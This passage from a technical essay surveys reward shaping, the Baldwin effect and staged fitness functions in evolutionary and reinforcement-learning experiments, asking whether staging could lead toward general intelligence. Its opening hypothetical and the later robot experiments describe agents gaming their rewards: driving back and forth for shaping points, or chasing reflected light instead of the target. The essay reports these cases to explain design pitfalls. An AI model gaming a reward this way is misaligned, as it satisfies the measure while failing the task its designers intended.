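Candidates may collect intermediate rewards without ever pursuing the final goal. If a programmer rewards the ball-fetching robot for every metre it moves toward the ball, the robot can collect more reward by driving back and forth forever than by fetching the ball. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which extra rewards avoid this problem. The paper deals with reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states, receives rewards along the way, and looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the total reward.

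Their method is potential-based reward shaping. The programmer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which estimates how promising it is. Moving from state *s* to state *s′* then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let the robot's potential be minus its distance from the ball, and let γ be 1. Driving from 10 metres away to 7 metres away earns −7 − (−10) = 3 points. Driving back again loses 3 points, so going back and forth earns nothing.

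Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks of finite length, the potential must be zero in every final state. A robot that starts 10 metres away and stops 7 metres away then gets 3 points for its approach and 7 more at the end. One that starts at the same distance and gets within 2 metres gets 8 points and then 2. Every robot that starts 10 metres away gets 10 points in total. Since every policy gains the same amount, the extra reward doesn't change which one is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any extra reward for moving between states that lacks this form may change which policy is best, unless it only rescales the original rewards.

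Later work extended the guarantee to potentials that change. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits Devlin and Kudenko with adding time as an input. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds the history of states, so the potential can rise as an agent completes subgoals in order. A designer can therefore change the intermediate rewards while keeping the final goal fixed.

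The property that makes this kind of shaping safe also makes it useless to an evolutionary algorithm that scores each candidate by its total reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that shaping leaves the order of all policies unchanged, not just which one is best. If a hundred robots tie because they all fail to fetch the ball, they still tie after shaping. Shaping helps a learner that adjusts its behaviour after each move, because the 3 points arrive right after the move that earned them. An evolutionary algorithm that uses only the total ignores this timing.

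To guide evolution, extra rewards must change how failures rank against each other while still scoring success highest. For example, the programmer could score the robot on how close it ends up to the ball and add a bonus for fetching it that is larger than any possible closeness score. OneMax changes the needle problem in the same way. Scoring success highest isn't enough, though, because the trap does that too.

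### How learning can turn a needle into a slope

The programmer can also keep the goal-only reward and change the candidates. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated organisms whose brains had 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) wiring patterns was useful. Each connection had its own gene, which came in three forms. A 1 put the connection in, a 0 left it out, and a ? left a switch that the organism could set during its lifetime. The organism learned only by trying random switch settings, and it kept the right pattern if it found it.

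*The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017) lists the settings. The population had 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 guesses. At the start, a quarter of the genes were correct, a quarter incorrect and half ?s. Organisms mated, but their genes did not mutate. Fitness was 20 for an organism born with the correct pattern, 1 + 19(1 − *g*/1,000) for one that found it on guess *g*, and 1 for one that never found it.

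Half-correct genes now had value, even though a half-correct brain earned no reward. An organism with ten correct genes and ten ?s has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each guess, and about a 62 percent chance of succeeding within 1,000 guesses. With only five ?s, it needs 32 guesses on average and ends up with a fitness of about 19.4. Organisms with more correct genes tend to succeed sooner and so have higher fitness, which lets selection improve the genes gradually. Learning could work only for organisms with no incorrect genes, and about three of the first 1,000 could be expected to meet that condition.

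*How to Shift Bias* gives the average fitness after 50 generations as 11.6 with learning, compared with an expected value of about 1 without it. Hinton and Nowlan report that evolution without learning never solved the problem. Organisms did not pass on what they learned, only the genes that had made the learning possible. Biologists call this influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect, after a proposal from 1896.

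Fontanari and Santos object that the original runs showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. The full Baldwin effect also requires genes for the correct pattern to replace the ?s. They ran the simulation many times, each time until all the organisms were genetically identical. With learning, the fully correct genotype took over in 16.7 percent of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. They put the chance of this happening without learning at about 1 in 10 million. Their results therefore strengthen the original conclusion that learning helps evolution find the correct pattern.

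They also found that learning can be too easy. When a few guesses are enough to fill in the last connections, organisms with ?s do almost as well as those born with the answer, so selection for the correct genes is weak. A takeover was most likely with about 2^(0.4n) guesses for n genes, or 256 guesses for 20 genes. Because the formula is exponential, 40 genes would require about 65,000 guesses per organism if it holds for longer strings.

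The saving depends on each guess using little time and energy. A thousand organisms with a thousand guesses each can make a million guesses in one generation, which is almost enough to check every possible pattern. Hinton and Nowlan reply that a guess takes much less time and energy than producing a whole organism. That is true of animals but less clearly true of simulated organisms, because guesses are part of evaluating a candidate, and Shulman and Bostrom note that evaluation typically uses the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm. The organisms also have to recognise the right pattern when they find it, and Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that this ability must exist before the effect can begin.

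Even so, the experiment partly answers leplen's question about whether simulated creatures would have time to learn before they were scored. Time to learn can make a hopeless fitness function usable if some of the first candidates are close enough to benefit. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, showed in a similar simulation that cooperation can also give value to an incomplete set of genes.

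### Wide targets and long climbs

Learning in effect made the target larger, because organisms near the needle could also succeed. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) calculates how large a target has to be when the landscape around it is flat. It considers sequences of four letters, like DNA, and counts any sequence within a certain distance of a central one as a success. A random sequence differs from the centre in about three quarters of its positions. If the target region is too small to reach that far, the expected search time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. This is true even if the search starts a few steps outside the region, because there are many more ways to drift away from it than toward it. Running many searches in parallel from distant starting points doesn't help either, unless the number of searches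 also grows exponentially with sequence length.

A steady supply of starting sequences only a few mutations from the target does help. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that the duplication of existing genes could provide this in nature. Most of the searches still drift away, but with enough fresh starts one soon succeeds. The effect can be large. In the 40-bit needle problem, if a programmer keeps making mutated copies of a string with two wrong bits, each copy has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of being the target, even with no intermediate reward. Staged evolution can therefore help even without smooth fitness slopes, because a stage can be valuable simply for ending close to the next stage's target. This works only if the designer can arrange for the two to be close.

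A smooth slope can also be too long to climb. A string of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a path that rises at every step can still pass through an astronomical number of them. Kaznatcheev's *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) analyses the NK model, in which each of *N* genes contributes an amount to fitness that depends on itself and *K* other genes. When *K* is 2 or more, some landscapes have starting points from which every path of improving mutations takes exponentially many steps to reach even a local peak. If a standard assumption in complexity theory holds, no evolutionary process can reach a local peak in polynomial time on every landscape with *K* equal to 2.

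Kaznatcheev's *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019) went further by ruling out lower peaks where a search could get stuck. According to *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), Kaznatcheev constructed landscapes with a single peak that a greedy search, which always takes the best available mutation, cannot reach in polynomial time. In these landscapes, whether a mutation helps or harms can depend on another gene, but no two mutations reverse each other's effects.

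Mathematicians built these worst cases to be hard, and the 2026 review leaves open how much they matter for real evolution. They don't imply that the landscape for intelligence is like this. But they show that a fitness function can reward every step on a path to the goal and still fail, and that steadily rising scores are poor evidence that a run will reach the goal.

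## Experiments that reward intermediate steps

Mathematicians defined the fitness landscapes of the bit-string problems in advance. The landscapes for evolving programs and simulated robots are messier, and researchers usually have to run the search to find out whether it works. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports one of the clearest comparisons between rewarding only the goal and rewarding the steps toward it.

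### Nine logic functions in Avida

The experiments used Avida, a software platform in which computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each program, or digital organism, is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. Copying errors produced about one mutation for every four or five of the ancestor's offspring. The world held 3,600 organisms, and each newborn overwrote a neighbour or its own parent, so programs that copied themselves faster tended to take over.

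Executing an instruction uses one unit of energy. Every organism gets energy in proportion to its length, and gets more if it reads in 32-digit binary strings and outputs the result of a logic function. The only logic instruction is *nand*, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. Organisms have to build every other logic function out of *nand* and instructions that move data around. The reward doubles with each additional *nand* a function needs.

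| Function | Output is 1 where | Fewest *nand* operations | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | exactly one input is 1 | 4 | 16 |
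| EQU | the inputs are equal | 5 | 32 |

Each function earns its reward once per lifetime, and the rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine gets about 34 million times the basic ration. No function earns partial credit, so an organism that gets 31 of the 32 digits of EQU right receives nothing for it.

Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations with these rewards, each for about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations, and EQU evolved in 23 of them. They ran another 50 in which only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none, even though these populations tested more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the first group. They tested more because their programs tended to be shorter and reproduced faster. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of length 50, so both groups tested almost none of them.

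The simpler functions helped because EQU reused their parts. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. A single mutation completed EQU, but nearly all the other instructions that EQU depended on were already in place.

However, no particular simpler function was essential. The parents of the first EQU performers could do between four and eight of the other functions, and each of these functions was missing from at least one parent. Lenski and colleagues also removed the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time, in all 36 possible ways, and ran ten populations under each set of rewards. EQU evolved at least once under every set, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34 percent). With all the rewards, it evolved in 46 percent of populations,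 but the difference could be due to chance. A designer may therefore be able to leave some steps out of a fitness function, at least when the remaining ones overlap as much as these do.

The experiment supports two of the claims in leplen's objection. Rewarding only the goal failed, and organisms reached it when intermediate steps were also rewarded. The experiment doesn't support the claim that selection pressures must change over time, because a single fitness function included all nine rewards throughout. Organisms earned the easy rewards first because those took fewer mutations. To test whether staging the rewards would work better, someone would have to introduce the same rewards one after another and compare the results with those from the fixed function.

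### Steps that lower the score

Fitness sometimes fell along the successful lineages. In the closely studied population, 111 mutational steps led from the ancestor to the first organism that could perform EQU. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 percent, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, and only two organisms ever had that genotype. The next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation in the new EQU performer, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on it. They found the same dependence on a harmful mutation just before EQU in three of the 23 successful populations.

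Selecting only the best scorer in each generation would have eliminated these lineages. In *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, Barton and Zuidema (2003) found the harmful steps less surprising than they might seem. A mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction *s* survives for roughly 1/*s* generations, so one that halves fitness lasts about two. A second mutation has to rescue it in that time. This is plausible in Avida, where each instruction has a 1 in 400 chance of mutating whenever an organism copies it, but unlikely in most real organisms, whose mutation rates at each site are far lower. Avida's organisms also reproduce without mating, which keeps the two mutations together.

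This is fairly good news for engineers, who can set the mutation rate. A high enough rate lets a search cross a narrow dip in fitness, but raising the rate also damages more of what already works. A higher rate would not help much with a wide dip that needs five or ten harmful mutations in a row.

### Catching prey in stages

Gomez and Miikkulainen (1997), in *Incremental Evolution of Complex General Behavior*, evolved neural networks on a series of increasingly difficult tasks. The networks controlled a predator that chases prey in a simulated world. The predator can sense its prey only at short range, so it sometimes has to act on what it sensed earlier. In the first task, the prey stayed still. Later tasks gave the prey a head start and then let it move faster and faster. The population moved on to a new task once it had learned the old one.

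By the time a population has mastered a task, its members have usually become almost identical. Mating between them produces more near-copies, which leaves little variation for adapting to the next task. Gomez and Miikkulainen got around this with Delta coding, which saves the best network and starts a new population whose members are lists of changes to that network's connection strengths. If a saved connection has a strength of 0.8 and a candidate's entry for it is −0.3, the algorithm tests a network in which that connection has a strength of 0.5. The search therefore restarts with plenty of variation, but close to the last successful network. This is much like the steady supply of nearby starting points that Chatterjee and colleagues found valuable in their calculations.

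The staged search produced more effective and more general hunting than direct evolution, which faced the full task from the start. Direct evolution tended to settle on mechanical habits, such as moving back and forth, that caught some prey but would not work in new surroundings. A population can therefore get stuck even when its members sometimes score above zero.

This is real staged evolution, but the comparison leaves out the most important alternative, a fixed test that includes still, slow and fast prey in every generation and uses the total catch as the score. Direct evolution faced only the hardest version, so it may have failed because it had no easy cases rather than because it had no schedule.

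### A syllabus for virtual creatures

Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen (2013), in *Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures*, used a longer and more detailed schedule. Karl Sims had evolved creatures with simulated bodies and brains 19 years earlier. The most versatile of them could follow a target by switching between perhaps four behaviours, and nobody had clearly surpassed them since. Lessin and colleagues wrote a syllabus of ten tasks, each with its own fitness function:

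1. Move forward.
2. Turn left.
3. Turn right.
4. Turn toward a light, using both turns.
5. Move to the light.
6. Strike the ground.
7. Attack the light, by moving to it and striking.
8. Turn away from the light.
9. Retreat from it.
10. Choose between attack and retreat, depending on whether the target is vulnerable or dangerous.

The first five tasks roughly matched what earlier creatures could do, and the other five approximately doubled it.

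After each task, the program locked the part of the brain that had just evolved, so that later mutations could not damage it. It also added a control node whose output, between 0 and 1, scaled every signal leaving the locked part. A later skill could then turn "move forward" on or off as if it were a single muscle. When two skills conflicted, as the left and right turns did, the more active one got full control and the program silenced the other.

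Locking avoids a problem seen with the bit strings, where a search under a fixed rule had to discard every copy that damaged a finished block. But it prevents evolution from revising the creature's early solutions. The body's segments and joints, for example, could not change after the first task, even if a different shape would have been better for fighting. Lessin and colleagues suggest removing the locks at the end and letting evolution continue.

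The last task shows how much can depend on the details of a single stage. Early versions of its fitness function produced creatures that ignored the kind of target and always reacted in the same way to a light in a given position. That is a reasonable strategy under a simple average, because a creature that always attacks gets full marks on half the tests. The final version tests each light position with both kinds of target and gives most of the weight to the worse of the two results. With *n* positions, the score is

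(*f*₊ + 2*n* *f*₋) / (2*n* + 1),

where *f*₊ is the average of the better results and *f*₋ the average of the worse ones. With four positions, a creature that always attacks perfectly scores 1/9, or 0.11. If it learns to choose correctly at just one position, its score triples to 0.33. Under the simple average, the same improvement would raise its score only from 0.5 to 0.625. The researchers fixed the problem by rewriting one fitness function, without adding a stage.

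Unlike the bit-string problems, the syllabus also reverses what it rewards. Task 5 rewards getting to the light, and task 9 rewards staying away from it. A fixed function could still reward both skills if it tested them in separate trials and signalled which one to use, much as task 10 does. Lessin and colleagues thought that a single test of all the skills would be unlikely to make progress, but they did not report trying one, so their experiment shows that a syllabus can work but not that it was necessary.

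### Goals that switch back and forth

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tried changing the goal without making it any harder. They evolved logic circuits made of NAND gates, with four inputs called *x*, *y*, *w* and *z*, and alternated between two goals every 20 generations:

- (*x* XOR *y*) AND (*w* XOR *z*)
- (*x* XOR *y*) OR (*w* XOR *z*)

Both goals need the same two XOR calculations and differ only in how they combine them. Kashtan and Alon call these modularly varying goals. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) summarises the results. Under a constant goal, evolution typically produced a compact, non-modular circuit, in one example with 10 gates. Under switching goals, it produced modular circuits. One example had 11 gates, which formed two XOR modules and a third that combined their outputs. After each switch, the circuits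 could adapt by rewiring just a few connections.

The populations also reached a perfect circuit in fewer generations when the goals switched, and the advantage was larger for harder goals. If a constant goal takes *T* generations, the speed-up is roughly proportional to *T*^0.7. So if one goal takes ten times as long as another without switching, it takes only about twice as long with switching. Switching between random goals that shared no subgoals usually disrupted the search and rarely made evolution faster.

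Kashtan and colleagues explain the speed-up with a model simple enough to solve exactly. In its smallest version, half of the problem is to choose two numbers, *a* and *b*. One goal requires *a* + *b* = 1 and the other requires *a* − *b* = 1. The model also applies a small penalty to large numbers, proportional to a constant *ε*. If only the first goal applies, the search quickly reaches the line *a* + *b* = 1. Every point on that line satisfies the goal, so only the penalty moves the search along it toward the best point, *a* = *b* = ½. This takes a time proportional to 1/*ε*, which is very long when *ε* is small. When the goals alternate, the search moves toward one line and then the other, and soon arrives near *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, where the lines cross and both goals are satisfied.

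In this model, though, the switching isn't needed. A search would also be fast under a fixed function that penalises the squared errors on both goals at once. The penalties (*a* + *b* − 1)² and (*a* − *b* − 1)² add up to 2(*a* − 1)² + 2*b*², which slopes equally steeply toward the crossing point from every direction. Kashtan and colleagues use essentially the same function when they analyse very rapid switching by averaging the fitness over the two goals. The benefit comes from the information in the second goal, which a search can use without alternating between goals.

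In the circuit experiments, by contrast, the two goals conflict. Whenever exactly one of the XORs is true, the AND goal requires an output of 0 and the OR goal requires 1. No circuit with one output can satisfy both, so a fixed average of the two goals would have no perfect solution. The circuit experiments are therefore better evidence that changing the goal can itself be useful. But the speed-up is measured against a constant goal, not against a fixed function that also rewards circuits for computing either XOR. Anyone who already knew that the XORs mattered could easily write such a function.

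Later simulations confirm that changing the environment does not reliably help. A University of Vermont team simulated thousands of generations of digital organisms in variable environments and concluded, according to SciTechDaily, that change helped some populations find higher fitness peaks and hindered others. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2025) studied populations in Avida whose environment kept switching. Some populations evolved genomes that needed only one mutation to adapt to the new conditions. According to ScienceAlert, this happened only when the switches were far enough apart, ideally about 30 generations.

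### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) included several of the comparisons that earlier experiments lacked. The experiment started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, divided among 32 niches. Programs in each niche had to calculate a particular polynomial (an expression such as *x*² + 3*x*) on a simulated processor with no multiplication instruction. The programs had no built-in way to reproduce, so a program spread only if its code happened to copy itself over another program when the two interacted. A program that solved its niche's task was much more likely to interact. Five percent of the time, its partner came from anywhere in the population instead of from among its neighbors.

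In this arrangement, some programs evolved the ability to calculate quadratic and cubic polynomials. When Cicala and colleagues cut all contact between niches, the programs solved nothing beyond first-order polynomials, such as 2*x* + 1. Too much contact also hurt performance on the harder tasks. Programs that solved hard tasks tended to have ancestors from particular niches with easier tasks.

Cicala and colleagues then gave the whole population a single task, so 32 times as many programs worked on it. These populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks, even when the researchers replaced the pass-or-fail test with a graded reward for getting numerically closer to the right answer. This fixed fitness function failed despite giving partial credit, but it probably gave credit for the wrong things. A program can output a number close to the right one without containing any part of a multiplication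 loop, while a program that solves a simpler polynomial may contain a part that the harder one needs.

The successful version also had no schedule. Each niche kept the same task throughout, so selection pressures differed between niches but not over time. A lineage could still experience a sequence of pressures by moving between niches. When Cicala and colleagues wrote explicit schedules for the whole population, the results depended heavily on the order of the tasks. A schedule that went from easier to harder tasks did poorly on quadratic and cubic polynomials, while one that followed a common path in the ancestry of successful programs did much better.

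Several other recent studies compare staged with direct training in neural networks. The studies are indirect evidence about evolution, because the networks learn by gradient descent, but some of them match the total amount of training, which is the fairest way to judge a schedule. *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (2025) does this for a network that learns to help solve logic puzzles by imitating an expert. One network trained on puzzles with 5 to 15 variables for 300,000 steps and then on puzzles with 16 to 30 variables for 130,000 steps. This staged network easily beat one that had only the last 130,000 steps, but it did slightly worse on the larger puzzles than a network that spent all 430,000 steps on them.

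In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), a network learned to sort characters into 36 profiles based partly on the moral alignments of the game Dungeons & Dragons. Starting with pairs of opposite alignments and working up to all 36 profiles worked no better than training on the full task from the start. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a robot-control model, though the benefit appeared only later in training. After 5,000 training updates, the staged model succeeded in 4 percent of test episodes and the directly trained one in 21 percent, because the staged model had spent 3,000 of its updates on the first stage. After 8,000 updates, the staged model succeeded in 31 percent, about the same as the directly trained model after 10,000.

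Stages may matter less in these studies because the network learns by imitating an expert. It gets feedback on individual decisions, even on the hardest puzzles, so it can make progress without easier ones.

*Ladders of Thought* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of order. It compares language models trained to reason on easy problems first, hard problems first, problems in random order, or problems in an order that adapted to the model's progress. Random order is like a fixed exam with questions of every difficulty. Models trained this way learned quickly at first but levelled off at a lower accuracy than those that started with easy problems. Starting with hard problems was worst, and the adaptive order was best. In these experiments, changing the training over time beat a fixed mixture only when the order was right.

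### What the designers already knew

In all the evolutionary experiments, the researchers had a good idea of how the final task breaks down into parts. Lenski and colleagues knew the smallest number of *nand* operations in each function and set the rewards accordingly. Gomez and Miikkulainen could see that slow prey is easier to catch than fast prey. Lessin and colleagues drew a diagram of which skills depend on which others, and Kashtan and Alon built their two goals out of the same XORs.

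Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function, EQU, that organisms could build from simpler, useful ones. They replied that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. That is a good answer in biology, where the question was whether complex features can evolve when simpler ones are useful. But it assumes the simpler functions are known, and identifying them is the hardest part of trying to evolve general intelligence. The experiments also don't show how well a search would do if most of the rewards were wrong. Even in Avida, they tested removing only one, two or all eight of the simpler rewards, so the results don't show how many a designer can miss before EQU stops evolving.

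Cicala and colleagues relied least on this kind of knowledge, because their programs found their own route between niches. But the researchers still supplied 32 related tasks, some of which turned out to be useful stepping stones. They could write their better schedule only after other populations had solved the hard tasks, so this approach doesn't help a designer whose problem has never been solved.

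## Designing a sequence of stages

A designer who has no earlier solutions to copy must invent the schedule. Fukunaga, in *Application of an Incremental Evolution Technique to Spacecraft Design Optimization*, a paper from the second half of the 1990s, defines this problem formally. Suppose the aim is to do well on a final evaluation function *G* within a total time *T*. A schedule then consists of two lists:

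- evaluation functions (*G*₀, *G*₁, …, *G*ₖ₋₁), the last of which is *G* itself
- times (*t*₀, *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁), which add up to *T*

The population evolves under *G*₀ for time *t*₀, then under *G*₁ for time *t*₁, and so on. The best schedule reaches a chosen quality on *G* with the least computation. Ordinary evolution is the special case with one function, *G*, and one time, *T*.

Fukunaga warns that finding the best schedule is itself an optimisation problem, and thinks a general method for solving it is unlikely. A bad schedule can also take more computation than no schedule. Staging still requires a function that measures the finished ability, because *G* remains on the list.

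### Soft soil and hard soil

Fukunaga tried two-stage schedules on the design of a probe that NASA planned to launch toward Mars in January 1999. The probe would hit the ground and bury its front part up to two metres deep. The algorithm chose the penetrator's length and diameter, and the score was the depth it reached divided by its length. The final fitness function assumed moderately hard soil. The first stage used the same simulation with a different soil, which ranged from very hard to soft depending on the schedule. Each run had 50 candidates and lasted 100 generations, switching stages after generation 30. Fukunaga averaged 30 runs of each schedule.

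Starting with the softest soil gave significantly better designs than spending all 100 generations on the final soil, and starting with the hardest soil gave significantly worse ones. The runs were equally long, so the comparison is fair to ordinary evolution, but it did not include a fixed fitness function that averages scores from several soils.

Plots of the scores suggest why. In soft soil, every design that engineers could physically build went into the ground. In harder soil, some of those designs failed completely and scored zero, which made the landscape more rugged. The best designs had about the same dimensions in every soil. Fukunaga concludes that a good first stage has a landscape that is easier to search, with its best solutions close to those of the final function.

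A task that looks easier to a person doesn't necessarily create an easier fitness landscape. In *Improving the Performance of Evolutionary Optimization by Dynamically Scaling the Evolution Function*, Fukunaga and Kahng (1995) experimented with a pursuit game and a trail-following task and found that intermediate functions harder than the final one could also help. Staging worked best near the beginning of a run.

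The probe problem has only two variables, so Fukunaga could plot the landscape and see where the best designs were. Nobody can do this for a stage meant to lead to general intelligence, because it would require knowing where the final solutions are.

### What each stage rewards

A stage can reward a skill that scores well but doesn't help in later stages. This is hard to notice during the stage because scores rise as expected. It becomes visible after the switch to the next stage, when the population drops to chance level and stays there, or does worse than a population that skipped the earlier stage.

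Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, came close to this with a real robot with a camera, which hung from an overhead frame and moved around a dark arena. They evolved populations of 30 neural networks to control it. The first stage rewarded approaching a sheet of white paper 150 centimetres wide, and the next used a target only 22 centimetres wide. The network that was best at finding the wide target did very poorly on the narrow one, but Harvey and colleagues had carried over the whole population, and another member did better. Six generations later, a network could find the narrow target reliably. It could also follow a moving target, which no stage had rewarded.

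The schedule didn't save time. The first stage had lasted 12 generations, so the staged search took about 18 in all, while a search that used the narrow target throughout produced high scorers after 15. But the networks from the unstaged search did much worse than the staged ones when the researchers varied the task. This difference could be a real advantage of staging or just luck, since Harvey and colleagues made only one such comparison and say that it has no statistical weight.

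### How rich the world is

A simulated world contains only what its designer puts there. In *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species*, Hahm points out that a creature can't evolve a sense of smell unless the simulator includes odours and the genome can build an organ that detects them. Hahm suggests making everything out of a limited stock of virtual atoms. Creatures would have to consume these atoms to grow or reproduce, and the atoms would return to the environment when the creatures died. Plants aren't strictly necessary, but Hahm expects a world without them to be too simple for sophisticated creatures to evolve.

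In a world that is too simple, specialists come to dominate the population, and they score very well until some irrelevant detail changes. Several of Harvey's robots relied on features of the arena other than the target, and when the researchers moved the target or the starting position, these robots tended to chase reflected spots of light on the walls. Specialists can also block the next stage, because a candidate that abandons its specialized strategy scores lower until something better evolves to replace it.

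A richer world makes such tricks less useful but slows every evaluation. Harvey and colleagues used a physical arena partly because the computation needed to simulate vision increases rapidly as the surroundings become more complex.

The choice of starting point involves a similar trade-off. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, writes that a simulation can start with simple organisms, which are easier to describe correctly but need longer to evolve intelligence, or with complex ones, which are harder to describe but need less time. For each point in Earth's history, Hannun proposes adding the complexity of the most advanced organism to the time evolution then took to reach human intelligence, and starting where the sum is smallest. This favours the first multicellular organisms large enough to see. But the complexity values are Hannun's own rough judgements,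 and complexity and time have no common unit, so the result depends on how one scales them.

### How long candidates live and learn

Each of Harvey's robots was scored over a lifetime of about three minutes. Networks that worked well by day failed at night under artificial light, and vice versa, because none had been exposed to both. A 24-hour lifetime would have included both, but testing 30 robots one after another would then have taken 30 days per generation instead of an hour and a half. The researchers screened off most of the daylight and planned to vary the lighting within each trial. Adding variety to a short lifetime is much faster than lengthening it, at least when the designer knows what to vary.

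Some abilities need time, most obviously learning. Togelius, in *Evolution of a Subsumption Architecture Neurocontroller*, evolved simulated robots that had to learn which of two lights was the right one. The right light varied between trials, and a robot got feedback only when it touched a light. It had 400 time steps, and its score was the number of correct touches minus wrong ones.

Good learners evolved within five generations from robots that could already approach a given light and avoid obstacles. In one robot that Togelius analysed, the learning mechanism was a simple switch. The robot approached one particular light by default, and if that light was ever wrong, it switched permanently to the other. This was enough to pass the test because a choice between two lights needs only one bit of memory. A designer who wants general learning must therefore provide many different things to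 learn as well as time to learn them. One warning sign is a population that learns quickly in the usual trials but fails when the right answer changes twice.

### How the genotype becomes a phenotype

Selection can act only on phenotypes that the genotypes can produce. The simplest way to encode a neural network is directly, with a separate gene for every connection. Togelius notes that the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons, so a network of 100 neurons has about 10,000 connections, ten times as many as ten separate networks of ten neurons combined. Hannun argues that direct encodings become impractical for complex designs and that natural organisms all use indirect ones, in which DNA guides the construction of the body. One instruction can then affect many parts.

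If the encoding can't express what a later stage requires, scores level off no matter how long the stage lasts. A badly chosen reward can cause the same plateau. A designer can sometimes tell which is the cause by writing a solution by hand and checking whether any genotype produces it, but this works only for problems that somebody has already solved.

The encoding also affects whether mating is useful. Harvey and colleagues expected that with their encoding, crossing two different but promising networks would almost always produce a useless one. Two of their runs from random populations had made little progress after 15 generations. They then searched a random population for a robot whose movement changed when the white paper came into view, and filled a new population with its clones. Two runs that started this way produced very good robots in fewer than ten generations. So a population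 of near-copies can still succeed if mutation keeps producing useful differences.

### When to switch

The simplest rule is to switch stages at a fixed time, as Fukunaga did. Other rules depend on performance. In *Reactive Collision Avoidance using Evolutionary Neural Networks* (2016), a simulated vehicle moves to the next stage when its fitness passes 80 percent of a preset level. In *Model Evolution Framework with Genetic Algorithm for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a task's stage rises, allowing the agent to use more modules, only while the agent can't complete the task. Walker (2007), in *Developing and Evaluating Incremental Evolution using High Quality Performance Measures*, automated a form of staging for evolved computer programs and found a statistically significant improvement over evolution without stages.

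If the switch to the next stage comes too early, the population may not have the skills that stage requires. If it comes too late, the population may have lost its variation, as in Gomez and Miikkulainen's predator experiments. In both cases the designer will see almost identical scores after the switch.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) compares two evolutionary methods on two standard control tasks, repeatedly reversing the order of the available actions. Evolution strategies keep one network, test many slightly altered copies of it, and move it toward the better ones. When the order switched, the copies scored almost the same, and the method learned each task with only one of the two orders. A genetic algorithm, whose population was more spread out, learned both.

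Diversity makes the timing of a switch less critical. Another of their tasks rewards only one path, and each switch changed the actions needed to follow it. The genetic algorithm found the path again after 11 percent of switches, or 57 percent when the researchers also rewarded novel behaviour. A designer can monitor the spread of scores and behaviours and switch before it disappears. However, Nisioti and colleagues found that the more diverse populations also forgot more.

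### What to carry over

Forgetting is the usual problem with carrying a population from one stage to the next. Togelius evolved a single network for 100 generations to approach the correct light, then added obstacles and continued for another 100. Fitness fell sharply and never recovered. When Togelius removed the obstacles, the final networks did much worse than those from the end of the first stage. They had failed to learn the new skill and had lost the old one, probably because selection no longer favoured it while mutations continued. Retesting the old skills during the new stage would reveal the loss early.

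Togelius then compared single networks with groups of separate networks, and one fitness function with a sequence of them.

| | Single network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| One fitness function | Chance level when obstacles were present | Found the light and avoided obstacles, but made no progress when learning was added |
| Sequence of fitness functions | Lost the ability to find the light | Solved the whole task |

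In the successful version, Togelius froze each network before evolving the next, so the sequence of fitness functions was not enough by itself. Separate networks learned two of the three skills without the sequence, but only separate networks evolved in sequence learned all three. The staged version ran for more generations in total, but the later skills appeared so quickly that this probably wasn't why it succeeded. Togelius did not try a fixed function that scored the three skills separately, and such a function might have replaced the sequence.

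Freezing is safe but inflexible, and there are several alternatives:

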